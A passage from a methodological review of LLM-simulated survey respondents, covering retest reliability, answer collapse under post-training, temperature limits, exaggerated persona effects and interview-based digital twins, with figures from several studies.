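for m questions with answers Y_j. Here each answer has a variance of 0.25 and their sum has a variance of 0.9, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 0.5 / 0.9) = 0.89. In a human survey, that would be a good result.

The researcher then opens a new conversation for every run, with the same persona prompt, and asks both questions again. The first answer is again equally likely to be yes or no, and the second usually matches it. A run that answered "yes, yes" the first time is as likely to answer "no, no" as "yes, yes" the second time, so the retest correlation is zero despite the alpha of 0.89. A person with a settled view would score high on both measures.

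The retest has to take place in a new conversation, because in the old one the model can copy its first answer. Pasting the old transcript into a new conversation would probably keep the answers consistent too, but that consistency would come from the transcript, which would be serving as a persona prompt and could be continued with any seed.

Training on human answers can make the links between answers within a conversation more realistic. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trains a model on sequences of questions and answers from real respondents, so that it generates a complete questionnaire with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. The aim is to match the joint distribution of answers within a group. If this succeeds, it would produce a believable set of completed questionnaires, but it would not by itself provide respondents whom a researcher could interview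 a second time.

High internal consistency may not reflect the content of the questions. Many questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait, such as "I am quiet" on a scale of talkativeness. A respondent who always ticks the same side of the scale looks consistent if few items are reverse-keyed. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 29 questionnaires and found that those with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had a lower average correlation between items (r = −0.95). The pattern appeared in all ten prompting conditions, whether or not the model could see its earlier answers.

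When respondents differ, their differences can persist on a retest. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave questionnaires to 50 different models, and three items happened to appear twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5 percent of cases and correlated at 0.55. For averages over 35 other repeated items, the correlation was 0.92. The models have different weights, which can produce stable differences in their answers, whereas fifty seeds of one model share the same weights and prompt.

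### An early test with 401 runs

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) treated each run of a language model as a separate person. They collected 401 runs from each of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, drawing the temperature of each run at random between 0 and 1. In each run, the model completed two personality questionnaires from a single prompt. One has 60 items on six broad dimensions such as extraversion and honesty-humility, and the other has 42 items on dark traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. The comparison group was 365 people after exclusions.

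Unlike a seed, a temperature can create stable differences between runs. If the three answers in the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the average answer is 1.15 at a temperature of 0.5, 1.42 at 1 and 1.68 at 2. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* also points out that temperature changes the expected answer as well as the spread. But these "individuals" differ only in how closely they keep to the model's most probable answers, so we wouldn't expect them to vary along six dimensions of personality.

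Peereboom and colleagues looked for those dimensions with factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of an underlying trait. The human answers produced seven factors that mostly matched the theory, with a few misplaced items. The researchers had to exclude GPT-4-Turbo because its answers to some items never varied. The other two models' answers to the first questionnaire produced mostly arbitrary factors, and their answers to the second were unsuitable for factor analysis. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, as one would expect if the runs differed in how they used the response scale rather than in personality.

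Peereboom and colleagues collected another 401 runs at each of ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and again found no sensible structure, so the varying temperature was not the whole problem. In the human participants' total scores, honesty-humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits, from −0.33 to −0.57. The correlations between GPT-4's total scores were also negative, at about −0.23, and could have passed for evidence that the questionnaires worked. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were positive, at around +0.41, so runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on dark traits such as sadism.

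Peereboom and colleagues' result is now historical. It covers three old models, tested without persona prompts. For the test, they assumed that a model is like a population and that each run draws a member from it, but they acknowledged that a model might be more like one individual. They suggested comparing the variance between and within responses to find out.

### Fifty calls, one answer

New seeds often don't produce new answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first tested this on requests with a known correct result. They told GPT-4o to pick an option with stated probabilities, called it 200 times at a temperature of 1, and counted the answers.

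| Requested shares (%) | Shares in 200 calls (%) |
|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 98 / 2 / 1 |
| 50 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 40 / 30 / 15 / 10 / 5 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

The model was responding to the instruction, since all 200 answers moved to the other option when Jang and colleagues reversed the split in the first request to 30/70. In the third row, the model avoided the three forbidden options but never used the second permitted one. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent.

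Giving the model explicit steps for drawing at random did not help much. In one version, the model had to choose a number between 0 and 1 and then pick the option assigned to that number. When asked for a 70/30 split, it chose only numbers from 0.23 to 0.65. These were all below 0.7, so it picked the first option every time.

Acting as a random-number generator is an odd task, and persona prompts normally state no probabilities, so a test with survey questions is more relevant. Jang and colleagues used questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a large survey of US adults. They gave GPT-4o personas with six demographic facts and asked five personas each of 20 questions, 50 times per persona. In 57 of the 100 persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. In 80 pairs, the same answer came up in more than 90 percent of calls.

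Whether this counts as a failure depends on what a persona represents. If it represents one person, giving the same answer 50 times is desirable consistency. Jang and colleagues take the random-draw view, in which a persona represents everyone who shares the six facts, so the answers should vary. On either view, different seeds don't produce different individuals. In more than half of the pairs, treating 50 seeds as 50 respondents would have meant counting the same respondent 50 times.

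Jang and colleagues write that the random draw "does not exist", which is a little too strong. The software still makes a random draw every time, but one option has nearly all the probability. They say much the same in their discussion, where they attribute the result to the probabilities rather than a lack of randomness.

The collapse also varies among models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 to all 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100, while GPT-5.4 used 59 different numbers and gave its most common answer, 73, only 11 percent of the time. On five simple target distributions, five newer or larger models missed by a wide margin in 21 of 25 cases. GPT-5.4 came fairly close on the 70/30 request and on a fair coin, so researchers should repeat the calls before applying results from GPT-4o to another model.

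### Base models and post-training

Base models match the requested shares better, though still not well. Jang and colleagues measured the error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A model that answers 100/0 when asked for 70/30 scores 0.3, because 30 percent of its answers should have been the other option.

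| Model family | Average distance, base model | Average distance, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The averages cover five requests, and all three base models failed the two most complicated. Llama's instruction-tuned version did better than its base on the 70/30 request, with a distance of only 0.02.

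The error grew after each further stage of training in OLMo-2, an open model with published versions from every stage. The base version had a distance of 0.236, which rose to 0.321 after training on example responses, 0.411 after training on which of two responses people prefer, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the ones before it, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any single stage.

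More training in general is not the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly without instructions, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the 0.203 of its base. The base models in the table saw three worked examples in their prompts and the instruction-tuned models saw none, which could have affected the comparison. A further experiment avoided this problem by keeping the prompt unchanged. Jang and colleagues took the difference between the weights of Qwen2.5's base and instruction-tuned versions and added it to the base model in steps. The distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125 percent.

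This is fairly strong evidence that post-training narrows the range of answers, at least in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues had no matched pairs of larger models to test.

### How far temperature can help

Raising the temperature looks like the obvious remedy. The size of the gap between the model's scores shows why it usually isn't enough. For the 70/30 request, the leading option's score was more than 14 above the other's (the unit is the nat, for natural logarithms). At temperature T, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(14 / T), so a 70/30 split requires

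exp(14 / T) = 0.7 / 0.3

T = 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2. At that setting, the ratio between the two options' probabilities is exp(7), so the less likely option would appear about once in 1,100 calls. No temperature can produce an even split unless the two scores are already equal. A temperature of 16.5, if it were available, would also flatten the probabilities of all the other tokens, most of which are not answers to the question. The smallest gap that Jang and colleagues measured was 3.75, for the 50/30/20 request. Even that gap would require a temperature of about 7 to bring the first two options to the right proportions.

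In two studies, raising the temperature did little to make simulated answers closer to human ones or more varied. Using 13 Pew survey questions with 100 personas each, Jang and colleagues found that the distance from the human answers fell only from 0.490 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.463 at 1.5. Tsai and Lai repeated one logo experiment at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The standard deviation of the ratings showed no upward trend. It was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.29 for one type of logo, and 0.45, 0.41 and 0.43 for the other. The human study behind that experiment did not report its standard deviation. In three other experiments whose human studies did report it, the simulated standard deviation at the default temperature averaged less than half the human one.

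In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from sentences about everyday tasks that contained "even" or "only". For example, "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is not a good baker. For the "only" sentences, people gave an average rating of 4.31 out of 5, while the model gave a 5 every time at a temperature of 1. On a subset of the sentences, the model's answers remained highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation between the model's runs is noise around one fixed judgment, whereas people differ because they interpret the sentences differently.

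Raising the temperature widens the spread of answers in some cases. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested Qwen-32B in a well-known experiment on how much stock to order. Its answers clustered on a few quantities, and higher temperatures spread them out and brought the distribution closer to the human one. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) simulated 19 staff members of after-school programs with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For all three models, the answers varied more at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0, but their variance was still far below the human variance under every prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not go higher because, in preliminary runs at settings such as 0.7, the models began replying conversationally and stopped giving usable ratings.

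A wider spread can also make the correlations between simulated answers less accurate. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave three models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had them answer another as that person. For six pairs of questionnaires, with 40 people per pair, they compared the correlation between the two questionnaires among simulated respondents with the correlation among real people. The table gives the average error in the simulated correlation.

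| Model | Default temperature | Default + 0.2 | Default + 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.314 |

Every increase in temperature made the error larger. Random noise normally pulls correlations toward zero, which may have happened here, although these figures show only the size of the error, not its direction. Forty people per pair is a small sample, but all three models showed the same pattern, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

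In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, lowering the temperature made the estimated average answers less accurate with every prompting method. Tuning the temperature to improve one of these measures may therefore make another worse.

In one comparison by Lee and Wang, giving Llama 3.1 information about a person increased the spread of its answers far more than temperature did. They measured spread as entropy, which for five answer options runs from 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer to 2.32 bits when all five are equally common. On a six-item questionnaire, real people averaged 2.20 bits and Llama 3.1 without a persona averaged 1.24. Giving the model real people's answers to a different questionnaire raised its average to 2.01 bits at the same temperature.

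### Describing the spread or rewording the question

GPT-4o can state a distribution of answers more accurately than it can reproduce one over repeated calls. When Jang and colleagues asked for the probabilities in a single reply, the average distance from the requested shares was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when they collected answers one call at a time. On 100 Pew questions about real opinions, asking the model once per question how the public's answers would be distributed gave a distance of 0.22 from the Pew results. Calling it once for each of 100 personas and counting the answers gave 0.46.

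Personas matched to the people who had answered each question did no better, at 0.48, so a mismatch between the personas and Pew's respondents does not explain the difference. Describing also did better than the personas on the 25 questions where the descriptions were worst, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49. But a distance of 0.22 still means that more than a fifth of the answers are in the wrong place, and Jang and colleagues warn that nobody can check the accuracy for a new population without human data.

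In the synthetic tests, asking for a list of 20 random answers in one reply worked almost as well as asking for probabilities, but the lists suggest that the model wasn't drawing individuals. Ten separately generated lists had their 20 answers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. For a fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails. It was using its earlier entries to get the proportions right across the list. When the list had only one entry, the model went back to giving its most common answer.

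A description can't help a researcher who needs an answer from each persona. For that purpose, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt at random. Each call uses one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona text, for 36 combinations. With the same 100 personas and the same number of calls, this reduced the distance to the Pew results by 21 percent, from 0.46 to 0.36. Order and phrasing accounted for nearly all of the reduction. On the 13 questions used for the temperature test, raising the temperature to 1.5 produced about 15 percent as much improvement as varying the prompt.

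When a model's answers are bunched on one option, almost any added spread, even pure noise, will bring them closer to the human distribution. Jang and colleagues checked whether the variation added by rewording matched real party differences. Across 25 questions, the correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of simulated gaps with the right sign rose from 64 to 76 percent. Uniform noise would have blurred the party differences, so the rewording seems to bring out some of the variation the model can already describe.

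Varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the question doesn't create individuals. The method works by making a persona's answer depend on these details, and a crossed design counts that dependence as error. If a persona answers 4 under one version and 2 under another, its answer can change on a retest that draws a new version. A researcher could make the answers repeatable by permanently assigning each persona one version, but two personas might then disagree only because one saw the options in reverse.

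## Do persona prompts create stable differences, and are they the right size?

Unlike a seed, a persona prompt tells the model something about whom to answer as and can stay word for word the same on every call. Differences between personas should therefore persist on a retest, and they mostly do. This stability doesn't show that the differences resemble those between real people.

### Differences that last from call to call

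Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attributed 92 percent of questionnaire variance to their ADHD personas, the highest figure. Their models also described a typical workday, and three language models rated these descriptions for symptoms without seeing the persona. Persona accounted for 89.5 percent of the variance in the ratings. Five psychologists who rated 20 of the descriptions agreed closely with the three models' average ratings, so human readers seem to see the differences too.

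Both percentages reflect the wide spacing of the personas. Based on the published means and standard deviations, persona would have accounted for about 98 percent of the questionnaire variance with only the low and high groups, and about 71 percent with only the moderate and high groups.

Stable questionnaire answers don't guarantee stable behavior. In a second experiment, the models played personas through 18-turn conversations. The high-symptom personas scored about 28 on the questionnaire throughout, but ratings of the symptoms in their conversation fell from 17.5 at turn 6 to 14.0 at turn 18. Some of that drop may have occurred because the conversations drifted to topics where symptoms had less chance to show.

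Suchecki and Florès copied each persona from a real participant in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, so they did not have to decide how different to make the personas. Each persona has 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each answered 15 questions as every persona, giving 210,000 answers per model. The questions, none of which appears in the persona, cover trust in others, politics, immigration, income differences, authority, climate change, religion and life satisfaction.

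For 1,000 of these personas, GPT-5-mini answered every question three times in separate calls. The mean ICC was 0.825, so on average 17.5 percent of the variance was run-to-run noise. Pairs of answers from the same persona to the same question were identical 70.5 percent of the time.

The ICC was highest, at 0.947, for feeling personally responsible for reducing climate change and lowest, at 0.645, for interest in politics. Yet interest in politics also had the highest rate of identical answers, at 92 percent. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for nearly every persona, so repeated answers usually matched, but the personas differed too little from one another to produce a high ICC.

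Not every model is this consistent. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave open models personas with six demographic and political facts and read the probability of each answer directly from the models. The probabilities were so spread out that two answers drawn for the same persona agreed less often than two answers from the same person.

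### How much personal facts explain

Personal facts are usually weak predictors of how someone will answer a particular question. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people had judged short texts, such as how toxic a tweet was or how polite an email was. Facts about the judges, including age, gender and in some cases attitudes, explained at most 10.6 percent of the variance in their judgments, and less than 5 percent in seven of the ten datasets. By contrast, personal facts explained 72 percent of the variance in 2012 US presidential votes, but those facts included political attitudes and behavior.

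Hu and Collier also tested how well models could use such facts to predict people's answers. On a set of election-survey questions, one of their best models captured 81 percent of the variance that a regression fitted to the human answers could explain. When the regression could explain less than a tenth of the variance, the model often explained almost none. The models are from the era of GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the human figures are still relevant.

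Suchecki and Florès's figure of 19 percent for humans is therefore not unusually low. To calculate it, they fitted a regression to four fifths of the respondents and used it to predict the answers of the rest. They repeated this with different groups held out until everyone had a prediction from a regression fitted without their own answers. The figure is R², the share of variance that these predictions explain.

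R² alone can mislead here, because a model whose answers hardly vary has little variance to explain. Suchecki and Florès therefore put everything on the human scale:

explained variance = R² × Var(simulated answers) / Var(human answers)

On life satisfaction, for example, the persona explained 92 percent of the variance in Gemini's answers, and those answers had 0.90 times the variance of the human answers. The explained variance was therefore 0.83 times the total human variance, compared with 0.22 for the real people. The averages over all 15 questions are below.

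| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance, in human units | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Average R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |

The persona explains 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Answers can be over-determined without being narrow in range. Gemini's total variance is fairly close to the human figure, but the persona explains most of it, whereas it explains less than half of the variance in people's answers.

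Rerunning GPT-5-mini does not supply the missing variation among people. Its run-to-run variance is 0.098 in human units, or 12 percent of the 0.808 that the persona leaves unexplained among people. Run-to-run differences also don't persist from one call to the next, whereas much of the unexplained human variance presumably reflects lasting differences between people.

In the retest, subtracting run-to-run variance from GPT-5-mini's total leaves stable variance equal to about 0.52 of the human variance. If human reliability is 0.7, stable differences between people make up 0.7 of the human variance, so the model falls about a quarter short. The 0.52 is an average, and the figure varies widely between questions. It is 0.08 for interest in politics, where the personas are almost interchangeable, and 1.28 for whether children should learn obedience, where they differ more than real people do.

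### Which facts the models rely on

Suchecki and Florès measured how much each attribute mattered by adding the attributes to the regression in many random orders and averaging how much each improved the prediction. Among people, country, circumstances and personal values account for similar shares of the explained variance, at 32, 31 and 37 percent. Personal values account for 53 percent in Gemini's answers and 70 percent in GPT-5-mini's, while country falls to 14 and 9 percent.

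The models tend to give the most weight to whichever value sounds most like the question. When the question is whether government should reduce income differences, GPT-5-mini's answers depend mainly on how much the person values equal treatment, which accounts for 67 percent of the explained variance. Among real respondents it accounts for 14 percent, and country is a better predictor. The gap is larger when the question is whether obedience is among the most important things to teach a child. How much the person values following rules produces variance in GPT-5-mini's answers equal to 0.82 of the total variance in human answers, compared with 0.02 in people's own answers. A real person can value following rules and still think other qualities are more important to teach a child.

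The models differ from people mainly in which attributes matter and by how much. They do not use fewer attributes than are needed to predict people. By one measure of concentration, the explained variance is spread over the equivalent of about six attributes for people, eight for Gemini and seven for GPT-5-mini.

To test whether GPT-5-mini depended on its leading attributes, Suchecki and Florès removed the three most important ones for each question from 1,000 personas, either by deleting the lines or by replacing the values with "not recorded". Explained variance fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230 with deletion and 0.219 with the placeholder. The similar results suggest that the missing information caused the drop, not the shorter prompt.

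GPT-5-mini partly made up for the loss by relying more on the attributes it still had. With the full persona, the other 28 attributes could explain 0.184 of the human variance in its answers. After the three attributes were deleted, the same 28 explained 0.230, recovering 19 percent of what those three had contributed. In an earlier version that removed one attribute at a time, the second most important attribute took over from the first in 13 of 15 questions.

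The effect of removing attributes varied a lot between questions. For life satisfaction, removing income, health and main activity cut explained variance by about 90 percent. For whether to admit immigrants of another ethnic group, explained variance rose by a quarter, and the value placed on trying new things became the leading attribute.

### Shifted averages and linked answers

These findings don't depend on whether the average answer is right, and it is often wrong. Ignoring direction, the simulated averages differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. The two models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. Compared with the people they stand in for, the simulated respondents were more confident about taking part in politics, more worried about climate change, less religious and less keen on obedience.

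GPT-5-mini's simulated respondents also rate other people as fairer and more helpful by about one standard deviation. On general trust, Gemini is 0.56 too low and GPT-5-mini is 0.49 too high, so no single correction would work for both. Life satisfaction barely shifts in either model.

Answers about interest in politics show how badly an average can misrepresent a population. "Quite interested" makes up 33 percent of the human answers, 80 percent of Gemini's and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's. One in five real respondents is not at all interested, compared with about one in a thousand simulated ones. Suchecki and Florès note that the shifts resemble models' known tendency to give socially desirable answers, but their design cannot show whether post-training is responsible.

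The models' answers to different questions are also too closely linked. To measure this, Suchecki and Florès used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains:

PR = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²

The λ_k are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, and each gives the variance along one independent pattern of answers. For two questions with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, so PR is 2 / (1 + r²). PR therefore counts two unrelated questions as two dimensions and two questions that always agree as one.

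For the 15 survey questions, the ratio is 9.67 among people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These ratios imply that the typical size of a correlation between two questions (the root mean square) is about 0.20 among people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The stronger correlations in the simulated answers are surprising because a real respondent's mood in the interview might also link their answers, whereas a simulated respondent's separate calls share only the persona text.

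### One judge or many people?

These results let us test the random-draw account of personas against the typical-answer account, in which the model acts as a single judge. GPT-5-mini is the better test case because it has retest data. In the table, the judge's expectations match the real averages for each kind of person.

| | Random draws | An accurate judge | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona's share of variance | 19% | nearly 100% | 73% |
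| Correlation between two calls | 0.19 | nearly 1 | 0.83 |
| Total variance, in human units | 1 | about 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with the expected human answer | 0.44 | nearly 1 | 0.55 |

The first two rows clearly favor a judge. GPT-5-mini's total variance is too large for an accurate judge, but it would fit one who overweights some cues.

The masking experiment adds independent support. Suppose a persona no longer mentions how someone feels about rules. The shorter description fits a more varied group of people, so answers sampled for that persona should vary more too. The variance that the attribute used to explain should become unexplained, leaving the total unchanged. But when Suchecki and Florès deleted the three attributes, the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers fell by 0.197, while the unexplained variance rose only from 0.186 to 0.198, so the total fell by about 0.185.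 The average share of the most common answer to each question rose from 45 to 55 percent, which shows that the model moved toward a standard answer when it had less information, instead of giving a wider range.

The last row of the table shows how closely answers match the expected human answer, which is the regression's prediction for someone with a given persona. Suchecki and Florès emphasize that both models' answers correlate with it more strongly than real people's do, at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini against 0.44. But a model that predicted this answer perfectly except for run-to-run noise would reach about 0.91, the square root of the ICC. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from errors in the models' predictions of how people with a given persona answer.

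The paper also measures the average squared distance between answers and the expected human answer. After correcting for level shifts, it is 0.808 for people, 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini. The models' lower distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because giving every persona the same average answer would yield a distance of only about 0.2. The retest and masking results are stronger evidence. They suggest that the personas' answers reflect a single set of firm views, many of them exaggerated, about how a rule-follower or a nature lover thinks.

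### Could noisy surveys explain the gap?

People may look unpredictable only because surveys measure them badly. Someone may misread a question or choose 6 instead of 7 for no reason, and no list of personal facts could predict that. To check, Suchecki and Florès corrected both R² values for measurement error, using a range of assumed reliabilities for the humans and GPT-5-mini's own ICCs for the model.

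The correction narrows the gap but leaves most of it. GPT-5-mini's R² becomes 0.88, while the human R² reaches only 0.38 even if reliability is as low as 0.5. For the human R² to match the model's, reliability on the median question would have to be 0.222, which would make more than three quarters of the variance in people's answers noise. Even for interest in politics, where the gap is easiest to close, it would have to fall to 0.328.

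Random noise adds to the total variance of human answers but does not change the absolute amount that personal facts explain. A different reliability would rescale 0.192 and 0.468 equally, so the second would still be 2.4 times the first. Random noise also cannot explain the level shifts, because random errors average out.

Noise affects the count of dimensions, although Suchecki and Florès treat the two as separate matters. It weakens correlations between questions, so people's answers look more independent than their underlying attitudes are. If people's answers to every question had a reliability of 0.7, with independent errors, correcting for noise would lower the human count from 9.7 to about 7.1. The same correction using the model's average ICC would lower GPT-5-mini's count from 5.3 to about 4.1. The gap would be smaller, but people would still have many more dimensions.

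Researchers could replace the assumed values with reliability estimates from the European Social Survey where those estimates cover the same questions. According to its *Data Quality Assessment*, the survey estimates reliability by running experiments that repeat questions with different response scales. *Measurement quality of 67 common social sciences questions across countries and languages* (2021) draws on 28 of these experiments.

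### Newer models and other surveys

Suchecki and Florès tested only two models, both small and no longer recent. Gemini ran at temperature 0 and GPT-5-mini at a fixed temperature of 1, so some of the differences between them may come from sampling. Sampling differences are unlikely to explain the persona's large share of the variance, because more sampling noise should reduce that share, yet it was higher for GPT-5-mini. The retest covered only GPT-5-mini with one prompt.

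The prompt may have encouraged the models to rely on values. It was always in English, told the model to answer as a "consumer", and listed the 21 values directly before the question. Florès also founded a company that sells synthetic samples, though these results are unfavorable to that product.

Exaggerated persona effects also appear with other models, surveys and prompts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave demographic personas to two Claude and two Llama models and compared their answers with large surveys. Among Americans, political views explain about 10 percent of the variance in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models they explain 60 to 69 percent. For confidence in banks, they explain 1.5 percent among people and up to 67 percent in the models. The larger models exaggerated the effects at least as much as the smallest.

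The typical excess was far smaller than in those extreme cases. Across the US questions and demographic facts, the median was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Some of that may be due to the small sample. Chen and colleagues simulated only about 100 personas per question, and sorting 100 answers into seven groups at random will make the groups appear to explain about 6 percent of the variance. This can't account for a figure of 60 percent, but it could account for a good part of the median.

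Bang and colleagues used larger samples and checked for this kind of error by comparing human samples with one another. In three US surveys, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance in simulated answers as in human ones. Between two human samples, the same ratio was 1.0 to 1.2. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was also 1.4 to 2.2 times as large in the simulated answers as in the human ones. The personas contained no list of values, so the exaggeration does not depend on placing values next to the question.

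The ratio of 7.6 came from GPT-6.1-Sol, a much newer model than either model Suchecki and Florès used. The comparison with the other models isn't quite fair, because it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, and its earlier answers could have made the later ones follow the same party line more closely. Still, there is no sign here that newer models avoid the problem.

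## Does a simulated person match the real person it was built from?

A list of 31 attributes, or of six as in Bang and colleagues' study, leaves out a lot about a person. Some researchers have therefore given a model much more information about each person, such as a long interview or several hundred survey answers, and compared the model's answers with that person's own. They call this kind of simulated respondent a digital twin.

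### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for digital twins in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, roughly matched to the population, and had an AI interview each of them for about two hours. Sociologists had written the script for another project, so it wasn't tailored to the later tests. It began with the person's life story and went on to subjects such as race and policing. The AI added about 82 follow-up questions of its own, and the average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

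To create a twin, Park and colleagues put the whole transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. Participants and twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games, in which the participants could win real money. The participants repeated all of this two weeks later.

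The twins gave the same GSS answer as their person 68.85 percent of the time. The participants repeated their own answer 81.25 percent of the time. Park and colleagues divide one figure by the other:

normalized accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

The division adjusts for people's inconsistency, which a twin shouldn't have to reproduce. If 90 percent of people answer yes to a question, a program that always answers yes is right 90 percent of the time, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that the twins captured 85 percent of what distinguishes one person from another. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and twins given a short self-description scored 0.70. The interview raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85, a little under half of the way from the demographic twins' score to 1, which would match the participants' own consistency.

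Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose someone answers yes to a question four times in five, at random. Two of their answers agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a twin that always says yes agrees with them 80 percent of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68). A twin can therefore score higher by answering more consistently than the person does. In a 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. When they ran the interview twins twice, 96 percent of the twins' GSS answers stayed the same, compared with 80 percent of the people's.

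The 2024 paper reported correlations between twins and participants of 0.78 for personality and 0.66 for the games. These compare each person's five trait scores, or five game choices, with their twin's. Most people are more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin with an average profile will correlate well with nearly everyone. The revised paper also gives correlations across people, which show whether the differences between twins match the differences between participants.

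| | Across one person's five scores | Across people, one trait or game at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Personality: interview twins | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Personality: same people two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Games: interview twins | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Games: same people two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The personality twins still do fairly well in the last column. The game twins' answers reflect which games attract larger amounts but give little indication of which people are generous.

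### Nineteen new studies

The other large project began with the Twin-2K-500 dataset. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions in four waves, taking nearly two and a half hours in all. The questions covered demographics, 19 personality tests, cognitive ability, economic preferences and some classic experiments on biases. The fourth wave repeated 88 earlier questions, which let researchers measure how consistent each person was. In the first test, twins built from these records were 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent of the participants' own consistency, which looks similar to Park and colleagues' result.

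Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the same twins a harder test. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article or accept an algorithm's hiring decisions. Most of the new questions had no published results that a model could have learned in training. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with its person's full record in the prompt, about 128,000 characters. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with 14 demographic facts about the person and with no information about the person.

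Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with that distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which has a length of 6, and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlations were computed across people, separately for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
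|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

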